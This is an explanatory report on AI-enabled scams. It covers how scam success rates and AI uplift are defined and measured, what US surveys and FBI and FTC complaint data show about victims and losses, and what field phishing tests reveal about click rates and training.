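# AI-enabled scams and manipulation: how often people are deceived today, and what more capable systems could add

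## What counts as a successful scam, and how a success rate is built up

AI-enabled scams are frauds in which criminals use artificial intelligence to help deceive people into giving up money, information or access. The tools include large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations, and software that imitates a particular person's voice. Fraudsters and spies used most of these deceptions for centuries before the growth of networks made them a computer-security problem in the 1990s and 2000s, according to *Social Engineering (security)*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

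How much AI adds depends on how often these deceptions already work. The measured rate changes greatly with the definition of success, which could be a click on a link, a password typed into a fake page, or money taken from an account.

### Social engineering, phishing and scams

Social engineering means using deception or pressure to get people to hand over money, information or access. For example, a caller might pose as the company's IT desk and ask an employee to read out a login code. Some definitions are narrower. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions, including one that covers only attempts to trick someone into revealing information such as a password, and another that also includes fraud and unauthorised access.

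Phishing is social engineering by message, usually from a sender who poses as a trusted organisation. NIST's *phishing* entry mostly covers emails and fake websites, but attackers now use text messages too. In generic phishing, the attacker sends many people the same deceptive message to make them click, log in or pay. For example, 100,000 phones might receive a text about a parcel held for a small fee. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient. A woman interviewed by the polling company Gallup for *United States of Scams* (2026) described a case that fits this definition. Her father was issuing his firm's payroll when he got an email, apparently from an employee, asking him to change the account for that day's direct deposit. He was busy and did it at once.

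Gallup defines a scam as "being deceived into losing money". For example, one interviewee paid a deposit and further rent on a home from a fraudulent listing. Gallup excludes identity theft, fraudulent card charges and card skimming unless the criminal personally tricked the victim. The Federal Reserve publishes a broader definition from a payments industry work group: "the use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". This definition can include failed attempts. It also covers both payments victims make themselves and payments thieves make after victims have given away access to their accounts.

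US federal agencies have no common definition of a scam, as Bagdoyan (2026), in *Consumer Protection*, told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit body. The office had recommended that three agencies agree on one, and the FBI disagreed. The definition used affects who is counted. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, in *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026), counts people as having experienced a scam if they sought further information or opened a link, even if they lost nothing, and calls the resulting share a victimisation rate. The term also has a stricter sense that bears on harm, which is the share of a population that loses money to a scam in a given period.

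### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Scammers, doctors and advertisers all influence people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tests a Google model on human participants, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds of influence. Their widest category is persuasion, which covers any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is not persuasion, because it forcibly restricts a person's choices.

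Real scams can be hard to classify as deception or coercion. A caller who poses as a sheriff's deputy and falsely threatens immediate arrest is deceiving the target, though the call can look like coercion. A blackmailer who really has someone's private photographs is using coercion and may not lie at all. Gallup's definition would exclude the blackmailer.

Manipulation does not need false statements, since it can also exploit mental shortcuts and biases, as Akbulut and colleagues note. One of Gallup's interviewees had posted online that two of her cats were missing. A caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department put her through to a supposed emergency vet, who claimed to have one of them and wanted payment for surgery. The clinic was invented, but the story fit because her cats really were missing.

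Job scams go further and stage real events. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that arrive by text and chat message, describes how scammers ask victims to deposit cryptocurrency and at first return small deposits with "profits" on top. Victims correctly see that they got back more than they paid in, then wrongly conclude, without much help, that larger deposits will come back too. Checking messages for false sentences would therefore miss part of what makes a scam work. An LLM that wrote nothing untrue could still give a scammer warm, well-timed messages that accurately describe the target's troubles.

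Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the harm of being manipulated from any harm that follows. They separately measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it (its efficacy). Scam success rates measure efficacy, so an email that the recipient deletes counts only as an attempt, however manipulative it is.

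### The scam funnel

Between the sending of a message and the loss of money lie several steps, and some people drop out at each. This is the scam funnel:

1. Delivered: the message gets past filters and reaches the person.
2. Noticed: the person sees it.
3. Answered or clicked: the person replies or follows the link.
4. Trusted: the person believes the story enough to go on.
5. Paid: the person sends money, or gives access that lets the scammer take it.
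6. Not recovered: no bank stops or reverses the payment.

Researchers divide the funnel into stages differently. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that was sending spam and followed its messages through five stages: addresses targeted, messages accepted by a mail server, messages in the inbox, visits to the advertised site, and "conversions". In the campaign for an online pharmacy, a conversion meant an attempt to check out. The researchers' harmless copy of the shop took no payment details, so they could not tell who would have paid.

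Scams that run through conversation need to be divided into different stages. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how a scam conversation will develop, uses three phases: initial contact, engagement and termination. The job scams in *Anansi* have a longer middle phase. A supposed recruiter claims to have found the target's résumé, asks about their background, then passes them to a "trainer" on another messaging service, who gets them to register on a fake company site. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers first demand a minimum balance, then ask for larger and larger deposits, and disappear after a final large payment. Because one victim reaches the "paid" step many times, a yes-or-no success rate leaves out most of the damage.

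A scam can also fail very late. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) divides scam targets into those who did not engage, those who engaged but lost nothing, and those who engaged and lost money. The second group includes people whom a bank teller or cashier stopped just before they paid. Some scammers prepare for this by coaching their targets on how to answer a teller's questions.

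An invented phishing campaign shows how much the choice of step matters. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive, each to a different person.

| Step | People | Share of the previous step | Share of those who received the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 10,000 | – | 100% |
| Clicked | 400 | 4% | 4% |
| Entered a login | 100 | 25% | 1% |
| Paid | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The campaign's success rate can correctly be given as 4%, 1% or 0.1%, depending on what counts as success. The 4% is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. Under the Australian bureau's definition, 400 people experienced a scam, but only the 10 who were deceived into losing money meet Gallup's definition. If banks reimburse four of them, six are left with a loss.

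The overall rate is 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.001, where each factor is the chance that a person passes a step given that they passed the one before. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model cyberattacks the same way in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, assuming that an attack fails if any step fails.

Doubling the click rate doubles the payments only if the new clickers behave like the earlier ones. They may well be warier people, persuaded by a better-written message to click but less likely to go further. Suppose a scam gets 400 clicks, 25% of the clickers enter a login, and 10% of those then pay, which makes 100 logins and 10 payments. If better writing brings 400 more clicks but only 5% of the new clickers enter a login, the totals become 120 logins and, at the same 10%, 12 payments, so doubling the clicks has raised payments by only a fifth. An AI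 system that is good at holding a conversation could also triple the payments without changing the click rate.

### Three denominators

A success rate also needs a stated denominator. Three are common, and rates with different denominators cannot be compared directly.

A rate *per message* divides successes by the number of messages sent or delivered, which differ because filters remove many messages on the way. A rate *per person targeted* divides successes by the number of people, however many messages each received. If the 10,000 messages had gone to 2,000 people, five to each, the same 10 payers would make 0.1% per message and 0.5% per person. Such repeats do happen, as Kanich and colleagues found many duplicate addresses on the spammers' mailing lists. Some scams have no message to count, as when a woman interviewed by Gallup bought fraudulent airline tickets she had found through an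 online search.

A rate *per person per year* is the number of people who lost money during a year divided by the whole population, including people no scammer reached. Surveys produce this kind of rate. Gallup asked US adults whether a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household "into losing money or providing access to a financial account" during 2025, then asked who had lost money.

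Converting one success rate into another requires assumptions that seldom hold. If each message succeeds with probability *p* and a person receives *n* of them in a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the messages succeed or fail independently. With *p* at 0.1% and 500 messages, that is about 39% a year. By the same formula, a yearly rate of 5% is about 0.01% per message, so a yearly figure can look alarming and a per-message figure negligible when both describe the same population. In practice the outcomes are not independent, because someone who ignored the last hundred parcel texts will probably ignore the next, and a few people make a disproportionate share of the payments.

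The success rate also depends on how people enter the sample. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed only people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. Their percentages are per person targeted, but people who delete a message without a thought rarely report it. The researchers warn that the rates apply only to their sample.

### Relative and absolute uplift

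The base rate of a scam is how often it succeeds without the AI contribution under study. Uplift is how much using AI changes a scam's success rate, compared with a stated alternative. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the near-equivalent terms "baseline risk" for the risk without LLMs and "marginal risk" for the risk that LLMs add.

Relative uplift is the change as a proportion of the base rate, and absolute uplift is the change in percentage points. If AI raises a payment rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the relative uplift is 100% and the absolute uplift is 0.1 points, or 10 more payments per 10,000 people. If it raises a rate from 20% to 30%, the relative uplift is only 50%, but the absolute uplift is 10 points, or 1,000 more payments per 10,000 people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating added risk in absolute terms, using the example that a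 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That seems right for judging harm, but relative uplift is still useful for comparing tests with different base rates, as long as the base rates are reported too.

The uplift from AI can be positive or negative depending on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose an AI-written message gets a 4% click rate, a stock template 2% and a skilled human writer 5%. The uplift is plus two percentage points against the template and minus one against the human. The right comparison is with what the criminal would otherwise have done, and most criminals do not have a skilled writer available for every target.

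*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers measure added risk from different baselines, and that total risk can rise unnoticed when those baselines shift. If five successive models each add 0.02 percentage points to a payment rate of 0.1%, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they double the rate. Recent crime figures have a similar problem as a baseline, because some of the scammers were already using AI.

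The comparison should also account for defences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls for any claim about misuse to address how large the risk already was, how well existing defences cope, and what evidence there is that AI gets past them. An experiment that places its emails directly in the inbox skips the spam filter, so any uplift it measures applies only to the steps after filtering.

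### Three ways harm can grow

Expected losses equal the number of attempts times the success rate per attempt times the average loss per victim. If scammers send one million messages, 0.1% of them lead to a payment, and the average loss is 500 dollars, victims lose 500,000 dollars in total. AI could raise any of the three factors. Doubling one doubles the losses, and doubling all three multiplies them by eight.

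Murray and colleagues use almost the same breakdown for cyberattacks, except that they split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They call a rise in attempts "volume uplift", a rise in the probability of success "efficacy uplift", and the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims "target uplift". *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applies the scheme to spear phishing against a large US company. Its scenario starts with the attackers and their attempts, followed by three steps that each have a probability, and then the economic damage per attack.

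Different kinds of evidence reflect different factors. A phishing experiment fixes the number of emails in advance and takes no one's money, so it can detect only a change in the success rate. A yearly victimisation rate rises with both the number of attempts and their quality, and a national total of losses also depends on how much each victim loses. A rise in that total alone is therefore weak evidence that scams have become more convincing.

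The factors also affect one another. A flood of messages may make people warier and lower the success rate per attempt, while the number of attempts criminals make depends on what a campaign costs and earns. Wealthier targets may be harder to fool but still yield more money per attempt. At a 0.1% success rate and a 500-dollar loss, the average loss per message is 50 cents. If criminals switch to targets who are fooled half as often but lose 5,000 dollars, the average loss rises fivefold to 2.50 dollars, even though the success rate has halved.

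## What surveys and complaint records show about victims and losses

About 6% of American adults lost money to a scam in 2025, according to *United States of Scams*, a June 2026 report on a survey that Gallup carried out with the Stop Scams Alliance, an anti-scam group. In January and February 2026, Gallup questioned 5,173 adults from a standing panel that it recruits mainly by dialling random telephone numbers. Nearly every adult therefore had some chance of selection, and Gallup weighted the answers to match the national population. This makes the survey a better guide to the number of victims than complaint records, which cover only people who chose to complain.

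The 6% represents about 15 million people. A further 4% of adults said a scammer had deceived someone else in their household. Over their adult lives, 24% had lost money to a scam, including 10% who had lost money more than once. Ash (2026) reports in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* that 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree were victims in 2025, against 4% of those with one. The rate was also higher among Hispanic (9%) and Black (8%) adults than among white adults (5%), but it did not differ by age.

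### A few large losses make up most of the total

The median loss was 500 dollars, and half of the victims lost between 125 and 2,000. The mean was 5,578 dollars, more than ten times the median, because some victims lost tens of thousands. That mean includes scams on other household members, but Gallup based its national total only on respondents' own losses, which averaged 4,371 dollars. Multiplying that average by 5.8% of 267 million adults, or about 15 million victims, gives about 68 billion dollars. If each victim had lost the median amount, the total would have been under 8 billion.

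This makes the total sensitive to individual answers. Only about 300 respondents were victims themselves. Ignoring survey weights, one more respondent with a loss of 500,000 dollars would have raised the mean by about 1,650 dollars and the national total by about 25 billion. Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 114 billion dollars for the total. The 6% figure is much more reliable because it doesn't depend on the size of anyone's loss.

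That interval doesn't account for some errors. The true total may be higher because Gallup asked only about the most costly scam in each household, and some victims don't know they were scammed or won't admit it. It may be lower if respondents reported an older scam as happening in 2025, a common mistake in surveys about crime.

Losses are similarly concentrated in complaint records. In 2024, 5% of people aged 60 and over who reported a loss to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had lost more than $100,000, and they accounted for 68% of the money reported lost by that age group (FTC, 2025).

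The number of victims can therefore change with little effect on total losses. According to Ash, 56% of the scams in the Gallup survey cost 500 dollars or less. If AI doubled the number of those small scams and changed nothing else, the yearly victimisation rate would rise from about 6% to 9%, while total losses would grow by at most 4 billion dollars. An AI system that made a few long investment scams more lucrative could add far more to losses without noticeably changing the rate.

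The survey's funders have a stake in its subject. They include JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta, the dating-app company Match Group, foundations linked to the banking and brokerage industries, and Feedzai and Netcraft, which sell protection against fraud. A high total helps companies that sell protection, but it may hurt banks or platforms that lawmakers could make liable for losses. Gallup says the findings don't necessarily represent the funders' views. It also published its questions and the calculation behind the 68 billion, so readers can see how much the figure depends on a few large losses.

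### How the wording of a question moves the rate from 6% to 33%

Other surveys put the yearly rate about five times higher. For the Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025) asked 9,397 US adults about six kinds of incident: fraudulent card charges, online purchases that never arrived or were counterfeit, hacked accounts, scam messages that led people to give away personal information, ransomware (software that locks a computer until its owner pays) and fake investments. At least one had happened to 32% in the past year and to 73% at some time. The most common was a fraudulent card charge, which 48% had experienced and which a thief can make without contacting the cardholder. Only 24% had ever given away personal information because of a scam email, text or call, which was the item closest to phishing.

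*A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), an analysis for the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, puts the yearly figure at 33%. This comes from a University of Southern California survey of 3,812 adults, which defined fraud and scams together as situations where someone "takes or tries to take your money", either without permission or through deception. The definition therefore includes failed attempts and thefts that involve no deception.

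The match between 32% and 33% is a coincidence, since the two surveys counted different things. Taken literally, "tries to take" in Bera's question should include almost everyone. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 98% of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026). Most people who answered Bera's question must have left out ordinary scam calls and texts, but it is unclear which attempts each person counted.

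| Survey | What counts | Period | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Personally deceived into losing money | 2025 | 6% |
| Gallup | The same, for anyone in the household | 2025 | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Any of six online scams or attacks | Past year | 32% |
| Bera | Someone took or tried to take money | Past year | 33% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Lost money to an online scam or attack | Ever | 21% |
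| Gallup | Personally deceived into losing money | Adult life | 24% |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Lost money or information to scams | Ever | About 30% |

Surveys that ask about lost money agree much more closely. Pew found 21% and Gallup 24%, although Pew asked only about online crime and included attacks that deceive nobody. Bera reports at least $42.7 billion in unrefunded losses and an average loss of nearly $2,400. If that average is for people who were not fully refunded, about 18 million people, or 7% of adults, lost money they did not get back. That is close to Gallup's 6%, although Bera's figures include thefts without deception.

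The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that one in seven Australians (14%) had experienced personal fraud. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gallup's 6%, because the bureau also counts people who lost nothing.

Gallup's 6% is the best of these yearly figures for how often deception succeeds, because it counts only cases that involved both deception and a loss. A report that "a third of Americans were scammed last year" uses a much broader definition.

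### What reaches the authorities

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and 20.9 billion dollars in losses. These totals include ransomware, data breaches and losses by businesses as well as scams on individuals. The FBI classed 45% of the complaints and 85% of the losses as cyber-enabled fraud.

The most frequently reported crimes differ from those that cost victims the most. Phishing and spoofing (posing as a trusted sender) drew 191,561 complaints, with an average loss of about $1,100. Investment fraud drew 72,984 complaints, with an average loss of about $118,500. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so a phishing message that led to a larger fraud may not be counted as phishing.

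The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), puts fraud reports for 2025 at 3 million and losses at 15.9 billion dollars. These totals can't be added to the FBI's, because the FTC's database also includes complaints made to the FBI.

Most victims don't report to either agency. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 79% of scams to somebody, usually a bank (55%), but only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The share reported to federal authorities rose with the size of the loss, from 3% of losses under $125 to 11% of losses between $125 and $1,999 and 20% of losses of $2,000 or more. The average loss per FBI complaint, $20,699, is therefore almost five times the average among Gallup's victims.

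This is a problem for estimates of true losses that scale up complaints. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1, based on a 2017 government survey in which about 14% of fraud victims had reported to law enforcement. The method assumes that people report small and large losses equally often, which Gallup's figures contradict. Dividing the FTC's total of 15.9 billion dollars by Gallup's 13% reporting rate gives about 122 billion, nearly twice the 68 billion that Gallup's respondents described. Gallup's estimate could also be too low, since a sample with 300 victims will probably miss the rare person who loses a million dollars.

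The FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between 13.5 and 119.5 billion dollars to scams in 2025, compared with the 3 billion they reported, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). The high end is nearly nine times the low end because nobody knows how many very large losses go unreported. For Americans of all ages in 2024, the FTC's upper estimate was 195.9 billion dollars. With ranges this wide, national estimates are too imprecise to show whether AI changed losses by, say, 10 or 20%.

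### A rough success rate per attempt

Surveys also ask how often people encounter scams that fail, which allows a rough estimate of success per attempt. In Gallup's survey, 41% of adults said they encountered an attempted scam at least once a day. Counting one attempt a day for each of them and none for anyone else gives about 150 attempts per adult per year (0.41 × 365). With 6 victims per 100 adults, that is at most one victim per 2,500 noticed attempts (150 ÷ 0.06), or 0.04%.

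The true rate must be lower, because many people get several attempts a day and the other 59% get some too. Pew's figures allow a tighter limit, since Gottfried and colleagues asked about each channel separately. They found that 31% of adults got scam calls daily and another 37% got them weekly. The daily and weekly shares were 28% and 35% for emails, 20% and 41% for texts, and 11% and 22% for social media messages. If each daily answer counts as 365 attempts a year and each weekly answer as 52, the average adult gets about 400 attempts a year, which means at most one victim per 6,700 attempts.

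Many scams don't begin with such a message, however. Gallup found that 17% started with a purchase on a website and 12% with a post on social media, while 15% started with a phone call and 10% with a text. A fairer estimate compares the number of scam calls with the number of victims whose scam began with a call. Answers to Pew's survey imply at least 130 scam calls per adult per year. If 15% of Gallup's victims were scammed by phone, that is 0.9% of adults, or about one victim per 15,000 calls. The rate for texts is about the same, with at least 94 scam texts per adult per year and 0.6% of adults losing money to a scam that began with one.

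These figures are upper limits on a crude average. The count of attempts leaves out messages that spam filters stopped and messages that people ignored without suspecting anything, so the rate per message sent is lower. Other errors pull the estimates down, because people mistake some honest marketing for scams and some victims don't tell pollsters about their losses. The average also combines scams as different as a fake parcel text sent to millions and a romance scam that lasts for months, so it doesn't give the base rate for either.

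About a million people reported an imposter scam to the FTC in 2025, and roughly one in five of them had lost money, according to Quartz (2026). That rate is some 3,000 times the estimate per call, mainly because hardly anyone reports a call they hung up on.

If better AI voices and scripts raised the rate from one in 15,000 to two in 15,000, twice as many people would lose money to phone scams, but an experiment with a few thousand participants couldn't detect the change. Experimenters mostly count clicks and replies instead, which are far more frequent.

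### How often victims mention AI

Gallup asked whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake (a synthetic image, video or voice that imitates a real person). Respondents said yes for 12% of the scams in the survey, or about 57 of 472. The FBI found a reference to AI in 22,364 complaints, or 2.2%. Those complaints reported 893 million dollars in losses, 4.3% of the total. Of that 893 million, 632 million came from investment fraud. The 12% and 2.2% figures differ partly because Gallup asked about AI in every case, while the FBI counts only complaints that mention it.

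Neither figure measures how often scammers use AI, because victims can easily miss it. A well-written email doesn't show whether a person or an LLM wrote it, and a convincing voice clone sounds like the relative it imitates. The FBI's breakdown fits this explanation. AI comes up in 6% of investment complaints, but in only 0.4% of phishing complaints and 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them money. Yet the FBI describes chat generators as a quick way to write the emails used in this scam.

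The figures can also be too high. The FBI's label requires only that a complaint refer to AI, so a complaint about a fake trading site that promises profits from an "AI trading bot" can qualify even if the scam used no AI. Dubious schemes often advertise AI, and the FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about AI's power to earn money. Some of the 632 million dollars may therefore have been lost to scams that only advertised AI. The FBI also describes investment scams that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and automated chats, but its figures don't separate these from scams that only advertise AI.

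The FBI reports that total investment losses exceeded 8 billion dollars, and says the gap between that figure and the 632 million linked to AI shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

Average losses are also higher in complaints that mention AI, at about 39,900 dollars against 20,700 for all complaints. Most of that difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, by far the costliest common type, makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the averages are about 145,000 dollars with a mention of AI and 118,500 overall. For all other types, they are about 14,500 and 13,100. The remaining difference is modest and could have many causes. For example, people who lose more may write longer complaints and so be more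 likely to mention AI.

Even an accurate figure for the share of successful scams that involved AI wouldn't show that AI caused the losses, because some of those scams would have worked without it. Estimating how much AI raises success rates also requires knowing what share of attempts used it. Suppose AI was involved in 12% of successful scams. If scammers also used it in 12% of attempts, AI-assisted attempts succeeded as often as the rest. If they used it in only 2%, AI-assisted attempts succeeded nearly seven times as often, and if they used it in half, much less often. Scammers who use AI may also differ from others in skill or choice of target, so even a sevenfold gap might not be entirely due to AI.

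Some published totals don't correct for these problems. The Consumer Federation of America says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to Americans' losses in 2025. This figure is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by 7.1, so it carries over every error from complaints that mention AI mistakenly or leave it out. "Added" is also wrong, because the FBI applies the AI label to complaints already in its total.

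### What trends can and cannot show

Reported losses have grown mainly because the average victim loses more. Losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while complaints rose by only 27%, from 791,790 to 1,008,597. The average loss per complaint therefore almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700. The FTC saw the same pattern among older adults, whose reports of losses under $10,000 grew by 39% between 2020 and 2024, while their reports of losses over $100,000 grew by 351%.

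AI could explain larger losses, for example if LLMs let scammers keep up more long conversations. Fortune attributes the rise to both AI and cryptocurrency. The timing doesn't suggest that AI was the main cause, because reported losses grew faster before chatbots built on LLMs came into wide use (about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022) than afterwards (about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025). Cryptocurrency is also a plausible cause, because it lets victims send large sums that are hard to trace. Complaints that mention it accounted for $11.4 billion of the FBI's 2025 total. AI may still have added to the later growth, since nobody knows how fast losses would have risen without it.

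The FTC says the number of fraud reports was stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more convincing. The share would also rise if people reported fewer of the calls and texts that hadn't fooled them, or if the mix of organisations that pass reports to the FTC changed. These figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened, because the people who report fraud aren't a representative sample of the people scammers target.

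Changes in how complaints are recorded can look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. This seventeenfold increase probably reflects changes in how the FBI classifies complaints more than changes in phishing itself. The FBI didn't record mentions of AI among older complainants in 2023 or 2024, so that figure can't show a trend yet. Surveys that repeat the same questions each year would be a more reliable guide, and Bera recommends adding such questions to existing national surveys.

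Falling losses would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a country's banks start to delay suspicious transfers and its scam losses drop by a quarter. AI could still be getting more people to trust scammers, while the banks stop more of the resulting payments. The drop would be important for policy because it would show that defences late in a scam can outweigh whatever AI adds earlier, but it wouldn't show that AI adds nothing.

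## Click and response rates in field tests without AI

Many large employers test their own staff with simulated phishing emails. The security team or an outside vendor writes an email, such as a notice about a suspended account, and software logs who clicks the link. If the link opens a copy of a login page, the software can also log who types in a password. Many employers add a button for reporting suspicious messages, which shows how many people noticed something wrong. Staff usually know that tests happen but not when.

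Field tests give the best figures for how often generic phishing gets a response, because thousands of people receive the same email during normal work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers eight months of tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The average click rate across all the emails was about 12.7%. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports a click rate of 12.5% for 192,840 test emails that a research university sent its staff between 2016 and 2020.

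*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a third large study, reports an overall click rate of only 5.7%, but two-thirds of its participants saw a warning above each test email that it looked suspicious. A company with 56,000 employees sent eight test emails over 15 months to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff. Those who saw the warnings clicked on about 3.5% of the emails, while those who saw none clicked on about 10%. The warnings may work less well in everyday use, since the company put them only on its test emails and some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

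Without warnings, then, office staff click on roughly 10 to 13% of test emails.

### How much depends on the lure

Click rates for individual emails varied widely around that average. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, and 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Rates also differed widely between emails on similar themes, as only 7.6% clicked on a message about enrolling for staff benefits.

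| Subject of the test email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Outlook account suspended | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

Ho and colleagues didn't test why some lures worked so much better than others. Perhaps staff had seen many fake password warnings but very few fake dress codes. An email about vacation also gives people a reason to click other than fear or urgency, which they have learned to look out for.

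This spread makes it easy to misread an experiment on AI. If an AI-written email about vacation beats a human-written email about passwords by 29 percentage points, the choice of story could explain the whole difference. A fair comparison needs the same story for both writers, or many stories for each. The spread also means a criminal can raise the click rate seventeenfold without AI by picking a better story. An LLM that only polished the wording of a weak story might add much less than one that suggested a better one.

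### How many people click eventually

At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of staff had clicked on at least one test email after the first month, and 56% had done so after eight months. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, 32% of staff clicked on at least one of the eight test emails, even though most staff saw warnings.

Repeated exposure alone would produce most of this growth. If all the hospital staff had been equally likely to click, at a rate of 12.7% per email, about 64% of them would have clicked at least once. The actual figure of 56% is not far below that, so clicking was fairly widespread. Some people do click more than others, though. At the university, staff who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for staff who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people, such as their job or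 technical skill. They estimate that clicking itself raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

By the method that gave the higher estimate, the effect was about 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to money, and 11 points when it used exactly the same ones. People seem to be vulnerable to particular kinds of pitch, so knowing what someone fell for last time is useful to a scammer.

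An attacker who wants to break into an organisation may need only one careless employee. Even at a click rate of 1.8%, an email to 250 people has about a 99% chance of getting at least one click if each person decides independently, so better writing can hardly improve the attacker's odds. Better writing matters more to a scammer who needs money from each victim, because the scammer's income grows with the number of people fooled.

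Sending an email to more people also makes it more likely that someone will report it. Staff in Lain and colleagues' study reported about 9% of the test emails, and 30 to 40% of those reports came within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a real campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes. Over five months, staff also reported real phishing emails, and a search for similar messages found 252 campaigns with 28,830 emails. Such a search depends on the copies looking alike, so it might miss many messages that an LLM had rewritten for each recipient.

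### What training changes

An employee who clicks on a test email often lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. Researchers call this embedded training. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its staff to five groups. Four saw different versions of such a page, and the fifth, a control group, saw only an error message.

Training helped slightly. The trained groups' click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, and their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower after adjusting for the lure and other differences. On the vacation email, about 30% or more of every group clicked. How recently employees had completed their compulsory yearly security course made no detectable difference.

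One reason is that few people read the page. More than half of the visits lasted ten seconds or less, and staff completed 24% of the lessons. Staff who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on later tests than those who got one and didn't finish it. The lesson may have caused this, but people who finish security lessons may also be more careful to begin with. Staff who finished several non-interactive lessons did worse, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get several lessons.

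Lain and colleagues also randomly assigned half of the staff to training, and that half clicked slightly more, on 6.1% of emails against 5.2% for the other half. The training may have made staff feel protected. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

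A later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), did find a benefit from training. It followed 4,554 employees at a partner company through three test emails in six weeks. A notice about the consequences of failing more tests worked at least as well as a training page, which suggests that people mainly benefit from a reminder that phishing exists rather than from the lesson's content. Rewards for reporting phishing didn't help, and neither did making the most susceptible staff take the training. A 2024 review of 69 studies by researchers at Leiden University, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, similarly found that training improves knowledge and attitudes but changes behaviour only minimally.

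Companies that sell training report far larger effects. According to Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025), KnowBe4 found that 33.1% of employees fell for test emails before training. An 86% reduction would leave fewer than 5%. Roger Grimes replied to Ho and colleagues on KnowBe4's behalf in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* Grimes, who admits he is biased, calls studies like theirs "limited, sub-optimal" and says they never run training as KnowBe4 recommends, with tests at least monthly. He also cites data from 70,000 customers, fewer than 3% of whom have had a data breach while with the company.

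The objection about frequency is weak, because UC San Diego Health tested its staff about once a month. A bigger problem is that the customer data include no untrained group for comparison. At UC San Diego Health, changing the email alone moved the click rate between 31% and 2%, so a fall from 33% to 5% could come partly from emails that were easier to recognise as phishing. Staff may also learn to recognise a vendor's tests. Companies that buy training may also spend more on other defences, which could affect how often they have data breaches.

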